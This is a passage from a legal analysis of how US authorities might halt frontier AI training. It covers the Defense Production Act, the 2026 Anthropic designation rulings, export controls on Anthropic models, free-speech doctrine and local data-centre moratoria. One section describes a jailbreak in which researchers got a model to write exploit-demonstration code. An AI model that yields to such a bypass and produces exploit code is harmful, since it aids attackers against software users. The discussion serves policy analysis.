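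L-208 partly answers this objection. The War Production Board stopped gold production under very similar wording, in order to produce more of something else. A power to allocate is also a power to refuse, because giving scarce copper to a shell factory means denying it to someone else.

But the comparison works only if the government really wants the resources for another purpose. The board could name copper mining as that purpose. An official who stops a training run because the finished model might be dangerous has no other use in mind for the chips and may be content to leave them idle. The company would argue that this is safety regulation presented as allocation. If the official invented a military need for the chips, the company could cite the 2019 census case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation.

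The government's case would therefore be strongest if both motives were real. Suppose a new model could attack software on a large scale, and the government needed the same cluster to find and repair the weaknesses first. An order to switch the cluster from training to repairs for 70 days would look much like L-208. It would also have a natural end, when the repairs were complete.

### Whether Title I survived September 2026

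Most of the Act's powers, including Title I, were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend them to 2031. A committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but in mid-August it still had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The evidence that these powers survived is indirect but fairly strong. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that on 22 October President Trump used the Act to support the oil industry. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) identifies section 303 as the authority for a determination on petroleum. That section belongs to Title III, which expires under the same clause as Title I. The administration therefore treated the Act as still in force three weeks after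 the deadline, and Congress had probably extended it. However, a presidential memorandum cannot revive an expired statute, and it does not show how long any extension would last. A developer that received a Title I order would first check whether Title I was still in force on that date.

The expiry clause exempts Section 708, so the government could still sponsor a voluntary pause even if Title I had lapsed.

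H.R. 7688 would also narrow Title I by letting the President use its priorities powers only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The President can declare a national emergency alone, which weakens this limit. But he would have to name the emergency publicly, and a court could then ask how the order relates to it.

### The threat against Anthropic

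The government has come closest to using Title I against an AI developer in a dispute about supplying a model, rather than stopping one. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it put the company's Claude models to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

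At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. This account, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), is undisputed.

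Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought that the legal answer depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the existing model on new contract terms, the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation power gave him a respectable argument. But requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude would be demanding a new product, which Congress had not clearly authorised. By that reasoning, an order to stop training avoids the second difficulty because it does not require the company to make anything, though it still has to promote the national defence.

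Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth carried out his other threat. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do commercial business with the company, even outside defence. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two procurement statutes, section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

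Both statutes concern what the government and its contractors buy, so neither gave him power over training. Anthropic could have started a new training run the same day, although it told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss that large can slow a developer by leaving it less to spend on computing power.

### Two rulings on the designation

Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, and in Washington over the FASCSA designation. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure before acting. She also held that the designation violated section 3252, which concerns sabotage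 or subversion by an "adversary", and that Hegseth had no authority to order a commercial boycott.

The government's conduct undermined its case. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced the decision. The memo's author called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat, yet two days later emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin also pointed out that the government, in threatening to use the Defense Production Act, had treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days before Hegseth called it a danger.

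Anthropic relied on the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no authority to ban its products throughout the government, but Judge Lin held that the company had not shown this clearly enough. A President is in a stronger legal position when deciding what agencies buy than when ordering a private company to stop work on its own property.

In the Washington case, by contrast, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. The United States was then at war with Iran, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed military needs against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

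FASCSA's definition is broader than section 3252's and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage rather than with an American company openly building restrictions into its product.

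The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes this as inconsistent with the California findings. The two judgments give opposite accounts of why the government acted, but they can operate together because they concern different statutes and Judge Lin was also reviewing the wider bans.

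On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

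A developer that had criticised the administration could raise the same First Amendment claim against a Title I order to stop its training, especially if rivals with similar models could continue. Officials could weaken that claim by stopping every training run above a stated size, as the War Production Board closed every non-exempt gold mine. But a broader order would be more vulnerable to a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

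## The 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, less than four months after Hegseth's threat, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that under export-control law it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order did not stop any training, but the same legal authority could be used to restrict some of the people and data that a training run needs.

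### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending software against attack.

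Lutnick's order took the form of an is-informed letter, a notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The department can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments. It has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. Its requirement covered transfers of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties,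 and the statute allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by blocking all users, including Americans.

Anthropic staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter that Frenkel and Swanson described in The New York Times, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

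### The disputed jailbreak

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5, and their report reached the government.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

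Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The researchers had found a few simple vulnerabilities this way, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

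The two sides agree that the bypass worked and disagree about how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but it had an obvious interest in the result. Lutnick gave no technical findings in his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

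A jailbreak is an awkward reason for an export control because people in the United States can use it as easily as people abroad. Anthropic's solution was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests regardless of the user's nationality, and it reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Semafor reported another concern that fits export law better, which was that Mythos had gone to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

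The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in the letter, one from the Act and one from the regulations.

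The provision in the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Its wording helps the government, because it gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of such a control. But it applies to technologies the government has identified under the preceding subsection, through a process that involves several departments and a public comment period. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

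In an 18 June letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps and, if not, what entitled it to skip them. Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

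Kessler's answer is easier to defend under the regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets his bureau require a licence for any item covered by the export rules if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The bureau can impose this requirement by letter, without first identifying an emerging technology.

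Section 744.22 is difficult to apply here because it concerns military intelligence in listed countries, such as China and Russia, and Lutnick used it to block users in friendly countries too, such as a Canadian lawyer or a German hospital. The government could argue that these users might pass their access on, and officials examined "diversion risks" before restoring access for the trusted partners, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of military use some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

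### Whether access is an export

Even if one of these provisions applies, the department can require a licence only for an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the United States or releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The second kind is called a deemed export. Technology is released when the foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or learns about it in an oral or written exchange.

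A Fable 5 customer does not obviously receive the model itself. The customer types a request, a server runs the model and returns text, and the weights stay where they were. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) distinguishes access to a capability from possession of a technology.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had itself treated remote use of software on someone else's computers as outside the export rules so long as no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown noted that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. But a bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what an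 older statute means, so the bureau's opinions are probably the bigger problem for the government.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a customer can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, officials could say that access amounts to a release. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs it as object code, which people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from the object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code anyway, so the mere possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to be enough to make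 access a release.

The exclusion for published software is a further problem for the government, because the regulations do not cover software that its owner has made freely available to the public. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If using the model means receiving it, the company could say that it had already published the model; otherwise, there was no export. The government could answer that paying customers accept restrictions on how they use the service, and that the exclusion applies only when people are free to pass the software on. That argument is fairly strong for Fable 5 and stronger for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

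Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He called its legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could fit that definition. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs or the items those outputs might help someone build.

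The two views overlap. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess at its legal basis. He too thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. Both he and the Harvard essay treat the weights as the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology. The Harvard essay has the stronger case on what Lutnick ordered, but a narrower order forbidding Anthropic to show the weights to foreigners would have had a good chance in court.

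Such an order would not depend on the government's list of controlled technologies, because an is-informed letter under section 744.22 can cover items that are not on the list. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the list in January 2025, but the Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. The main risk for the government is that a judge might see weights as a kind of object code, to which the deemed-export rule does not apply.

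### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic publicly objected to the order but did not challenge it in court. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and also planned to seek an injunction.

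Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 Act. It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts but the 2018 Act does not. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. Legion would therefore have had to show that the order was beyond Lutnick's legal authority or unconstitutional, not just that his reasons were poor.

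No judge ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an item from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Once an agency withdraws an order, a court often has nothing left to remedy. The government made that argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a dispute over computer files for printing guns, when it asked the judge to dismiss the case because the State Department no longer controlled the export of such files.

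A plaintiff can ask a court to continue a case if the agency is likely to repeat what it did. Legion might have had a respectable argument that repetition was likely, because Lutnick had reserved his rights. Spencer Fane advised companies that the risk was only deferred and that contracts should specify who pays if there is another order.

In the standard example, a letter on day 30 would bind the company immediately. If officials withdrew it 18 days later, on day 48 of the training run, the company would probably have no ruling to rely on if another letter arrived in the final month.

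### Approval without an order

After June, officials influenced the release of new models without issuing orders. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had limited to a few partners. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. The executive order behind that framework states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

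The executive order lets developers show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. A congressman asked how officials could make the next company come forward if the arrangement was voluntary. Kessler replied, with unusual frankness, that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His reply is stronger evidence that the June order works as a threat than the timing of OpenAI's decision is.

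When Anthropic regained access, it promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but he did not explain what that meant.

Five senators asked about these arrangements on 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Among other things, they asked what law authorises officials to demand changes to a model informally while raising the possibility of an export control, and whether anyone keeps a written record. Without a record, outsiders may never learn what a company agreed to.

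All of this happens when a model is ready for release. A developer that expects a long wait for approval has less reason to hurry its next training run, but officials have not claimed that developers need permission to start training.

### From access to training

The June order covered two finished models. Anthropic could still sell its other models and train new ones, and it trained the new classifier while the order was in force. To stop a training run, the Commerce Department would have to apply the same law to the training itself.

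Suppose it sends the company in the standard example a letter on day 30, requiring a licence before any foreign person has access to the partly trained model. This order would be stronger than Lutnick's in one respect, because an engineer who opens the latest checkpoint, which contains weights, handles the technology itself. The training program is source code, which the deemed-export rule also covers. Engineers on temporary visas would have to stop working with both. Citizens, permanent residents and people with asylum could continue, because the regulations do not treat them as foreign persons.

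The company would find this order easier to obey than Anthropic found the June one, because an employer already knows its staff's immigration status and can lock some of them out of a storage system in an afternoon. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could exclude some of the very researchers needed to fix a dangerous model, and a company that lost most of its specialists might have to pause the run. But a run in progress needs fewer people than the research that precedes it. Meta reported that its run stopped hundreds of times in 54 days but needed significant staff intervention only three times, because software handled the rest. A small American team could probably complete the remaining 70 days.

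That team could also test the finished model, use it internally to speed up further research, and sell it to customers who had proved they were American. If officials feared that the model would escape its controls or help build a more dangerous successor, the order would leave both risks in place. The order would mostly reduce the company's income by closing foreign markets. At stage A, the prospect of that loss might discourage investors.

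Chip licences give the government even less control over a domestic site. A processor shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Texas needs no American export licence. The regulations define the "in-country" transfers in Lutnick's letter as changes of use or user within a foreign country, so the term doesn't cover domestic use. The company can therefore move chips or weights from Texas to Ohio without a licence, provided that no foreign person gains access on the way.

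If the company moves the run abroad by sending its checkpoint to a data centre in Norway, it exports the weights in the ordinary sense, and the doubts about remote access do not arise. The Commerce Department could forbid this with an is-informed letter. Export control might therefore be useful alongside another power. A state or county that closed the Texas site could not stop the company from resuming elsewhere, but the Commerce Department could at least keep the checkpoint in the United States.

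The department would have more influence if the company had trained the model abroad from the start. Many countries receive advanced chips under American licences. The department can revise or revoke those licences and refuse to license replacements. In May 2025 it also warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider that they knew would train models for Chinese military intelligence. This is about as close as export-control law has come to regulating training itself. Whether a licence is needed depends on the customer and the model's purpose, so the requirement would not apply to an American company training a commercial model at home.

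### Source code as speech

The main American cases on whether computer code is speech arose from export controls. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon or a sensitive technology and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, challenged the requirement over an encryption program called Snuffle. A district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The panel confined its ruling to source code.

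After the full court withdrew that opinion, the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a binding decision, much as Legion's did.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) arose when Peter Junger wanted to post his programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Officials had decided that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code but needed a licence to export the same programs in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit used similar reasoning about a program that unlocked DVDs. It treated the program as speech but upheld an injunction against posting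 it because the injunction was directed at what the program did.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, because people read, discuss and improve them. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because people do not discuss a trillion numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine, like the object code that the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on. This seems right for weights in general, although a researcher who publishes them so that others can study the model has a stronger First Amendment claim than a company that keeps them on a server.

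On this view, the deemed-export order is more exposed to a free-speech challenge than an order to switch off the machines, because it would restrict communication between people. An American engineer would need a licence before showing training code to a foreign colleague or explaining how it works. The government could defend this requirement by citing the technology's danger and the limited audience, but it would have to answer the free-speech objection directly.

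### The hydrogen bomb article

The strongest precedent for suppressing technical knowledge is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and relied on public documents and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out.

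Courts almost never allow a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it takes place. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and because no statute had authorised an injunction against them. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

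The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government abandoned the case before the appeals court ruled. Warren's decision is therefore the view of one district judge, and he made it under a statute that has no equivalent for AI. The export regulations are a poor substitute because they exclude published information.

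Officials who wanted to stop a company from publishing a dangerous training method would cite Warren's comparison of the two mistakes. Mark and Scher expect a court to demand a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which is easier to show for a bomb design than for a method whose dangers experts dispute. But the order against *The Progressive* concerned publication, so it did not settle whether the government may stop work that communicates nothing to anyone.

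### Whether running a computation is expression

A company that wants First Amendment protection for a training run has to show that the computation is expressive. Its lawyers could start with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court described both creating and distributing information as speech. They could add that a language model exists to produce text, and that a government that cannot ban a newspaper cannot get the same result by shutting down its presses.

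The government would reply that protecting a text does not protect everything someone does with it. An architect's drawings are expressive, but a city can still stop construction. Engineers can learn something from reading training code, but when a cluster runs that code for 100 days, nobody watches the arithmetic or can read the resulting weights. Mark and Scher likewise conclude that developing a language model is not in itself an expressive activity, even though they expect courts to protect much of what people later write with it.

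A judge who found some expression in the training run would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under that test, the government may restrict conduct that has an expressive element if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, such as preventing cyberattacks, and limits no more expression than necessary. The Court went further in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). It held that officials could close a bookshop whose customers used it for prostitution without any First Amendment review, because the officials were acting against conduct that had nothing to do with books.

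Under *Arcara*, a free-speech claim would probably fail against an authority that closed a data centre for breaking limits on noise or pollution. The claim would be stronger if officials stopped a training run because they disliked the political opinions the model was likely to express. The officials would then be trying to suppress ideas, and the company could use their own explanation as evidence against them.

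## The Lordstown moratorium and local control of data-centre building

Export law gives the Commerce Department little control over a training run that stays inside the United States, but a village council may be able to stop a company from building a data centre. On 20 October 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Lordstown, a village of about 3,300 people in the north-east of the state, did not have to consider plans for a $3.6 billion data centre. The village had relied on a moratorium and on zoning, the power to decide what can be built where.

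Zoning is part of the police power. A zoning code divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Some uses are allowed "by right", meaning an owner who meets the published standards gets a permit. Others need approval from a board that is free to refuse. The Lordstown site was in an industrial district, and village law did not prohibit a data centre there until November 2025.

### A draft plan and a ban

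Bristolville 25 Developer bought the land in February 2025 to build four three-storey data centres, and on 20 October it sent the village a draft site plan. Kellie Bordner, the planning and zoning administrator, replied the next day that the council was already considering a ban and her office could not proceed until it decided, according to Marietta Times' *Village with data center moratorium won’t have to consider site plan* (2026). The developer asked her to carry on because data centres were still lawful. On 3 November the council voted 6–0 for the ban, as The Business Journal's *Developers petition Ohio Supreme Court in Lordstown data center project* reported. The ban exempted existing data centres and any under construction.

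Bordner then passed the draft to the village engineer. The village's lawyer told Bristolville that the review was going ahead but that the ban would probably prohibit the project. Bristolville asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a legal duty. The village answered that it was "not refusing to proceed" and that the plan had "numerous issues", according to WFMJ's *Lordstown*.

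While the case was pending, the council replaced the ban with a temporary moratorium. The Vindicator (2025) reported that the council repealed the ban on 1 December, two days before it was due to take effect, although the court's news service dates the repeal to January. The council adopted a 180-day moratorium in January on issuing permits and on receiving or processing applications for data centres. It later added another 180 days from 5 July, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown extends data center moratorium* (2026), which extends the pause to about the end of 2026.

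Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) describes the procedure on which the outcome of the case depended. A developer in Lordstown first shares its plans with the village engineer and other officials. They work out the details of utilities, stormwater and safety, and the officials list any deficiencies in writing. The final site plan then goes to the planning and zoning commission. The developer can apply for a zoning permit only after the commission approves the plan, and cannot begin construction without the permit.

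Bristolville had taken the first of these steps. The court said that if the company had done everything required to apply for a permit, its arguments might have established a duty to act. Because the company had not done so, the village did not have to consider the proposal.

This is hard on developers, who need comments from the village engineer and a vote of the commission to complete the steps. Officials who dislike a project can work slowly until the council has changed the law. But the opposite rule would let a developer lock in the current zoning rules by emailing a sketch. Officials can also have a duty to act on a plan at an early stage. In *State ex rel. Kmart Corp. v. City of Westlake Planning Commission* (1994), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a city official had a duty to review a shop's development plan and put it before the planning commission. In Lordstown, however, the moratorium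 had suspended the duty to review.

Lordstown's mayor, Jackie Woodward, said that the decision "allows each community to decide what they want", in The Vindicator's *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (2026). That is a generous reading, because Bristolville had asked whether an unfinished application locked in the rules for its project. The village had already dropped the permanent ban, so the case did not settle whether an Ohio municipality may exclude data centres permanently. The court had announced no reconsideration by 29 October, according to the Ohio Supreme Court's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026).

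### When a right to build vests

Bristolville claimed a vested right to a decision under the old rules, citing two precedents. One was *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), in which the city changed its zoning after an owner applied for a permit to build an apartment block. The Ohio Supreme Court held that the owner's right to a permit was secure "upon the filing of the application for the permit".

In *State ex rel. Fairmount Center Co. v. Arnold* (1941), an owner's permit for a commercial building expired before construction began, and the city council then passed an emergency ordinance against such buildings. The court ordered the city to grant a new permit because the council had not followed its own procedure for changing the zoning and the owner would otherwise have qualified.

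The justices said in 2026 that Bristolville had misapplied both cases. Gibson had applied for the permit itself, the last step in the process. Fairmount had once held a permit and would have been entitled to another if not for an irregular ordinance. Bristolville had not applied for a permit and had not yet reached the stage where it could.

Ohio's rule is fairly favourable to an owner who gets that far. The law firm Vorys explains that in some states a right vests when the owner submits a complete application, in others when the authority issues a permit, and in others only after both an approval and substantial spending in good faith. These differences matter a great deal for data centres because developers pay for land, engineering and electricity agreements long before construction begins.

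A North Carolina case shows how a zoning permit can protect a developer from a moratorium. Chatham County adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026. By then, ECO TIP West had spent more than $11 million on plans for a 750-megawatt data centre and held a county zoning permit confirming that the use was "permitted by right", according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The company sued, and a state judge rejected the moratorium in September, as Beck (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. A ruling on vested rights exempts only the developer who holds them, so the county can still refuse others. Bristolville was planning a much larger investment than ECO TIP had made, but it had no such permit.

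Developers also use the vested-rights argument outside court. On 3 November 2026, voters in Sprigg Township, on the Ohio River, gave their township zoning powers, largely because of a planned Amazon data centre. On 30 November, residents asked the trustees for a one-year moratorium. Amazon's lawyers had written that day that the company was contractually bound to continue and had already invested heavily in the site, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026). The trustees, one of whom wanted more time, adjourned without acting. Contracts and spending alone might not create a vested right in Ohio, but a rural township would have to pay lawyers to settle the question.

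### What makes a moratorium valid

Ohio had more than 100 data-centre moratoria by October 2026. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an inventory of such measures, counted at least 24 jurisdictions with moratoria in Georgia and 34 in Michigan by April. Judges have ruled on very few of these moratoria. *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), an article on the lawyers' directory site Legal 500, lists the grounds on which a developer can challenge a moratorium.

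A local body's power to impose a moratorium depends on state law. Ohio's constitution gives cities and villages broad powers of self-government, and New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have statutes that expressly allow temporary moratoria. In Virginia, an adviser told a county board that the state's supreme court generally does not permit them, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). Two Virginia counties have instead begun rewriting their codes so that data centres are no longer allowed by right.

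Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium in May 2026 by three votes to two. RCM Hill, a company with rights to buy 800 acres there, sued in federal court for $100 million. It argued, among other things, that the county had acted *ultra vires* because Texas counties have no inherent police power and no statute lets them halt development, as K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) explains. The commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium and replaced it with a checklist of information that developers must provide. RCM Hill dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, WilmerHale reports. Because no judge ruled on the county's powers, the case is better evidence of which lawsuits a small county can afford to defend than of what Texas law allows. The checklist could still slow a project down, if the county has the authority to require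 it.

Procedural mistakes are a common weakness of moratoriums, because officials often act in a hurry in front of an angry crowd. They have to give proper notice, assemble a quorum and obey the law on open meetings. Many courts also hold that a council can suspend an ordinance only by passing another ordinance, not by resolution. In Logan County, Illinois, the board approved a 12-month moratorium in May, but the state's attorney, who advises the county as well as prosecuting crimes, declared it invalid because the board had skipped required steps. Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, reported that this cleared the way for a vote on a $5 billion data centre planned by Hut 8. Local officials could still block the project without a moratorium, because it also needed approval from the village board of Latham. By late July that board apparently lacked the votes to approve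 it and had cancelled its meeting, according to Illinois Times.

A moratorium must also be short. According to Legal 500, courts tend to accept about 12 months if the authority spends them studying the problem and writing rules, and would be suspicious of an authority that announced such work and never did it. Lordstown's two periods add up to 360 days, so a third period would test that limit. K-Nova, another developer, has petitioned the Ohio Supreme Court against an 18-month moratorium in the village of Commercial Point, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*.

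The time limit is connected to a rule against exclusionary zoning, which bars a municipality from excluding a lawful land use altogether. Pennsylvania applies the rule strictly, and other states less so. According to Legal 500, a permanent ban on data centres would almost certainly fail for this reason.

In November 2026, voters in a dozen Ohio cities nevertheless approved charter amendments against very large data centres, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Trenton's amendment, which passed with 80 per cent of the vote, prohibits data centres of more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Because smaller data centres remain lawful, the city has a decent answer to a claim that it excludes them altogether. But a charter amendment must comply with the state and federal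 constitutions like any other local law, and it has no end date to make it look reasonable. Legal 500's prediction may hold in some states but not in Ohio.
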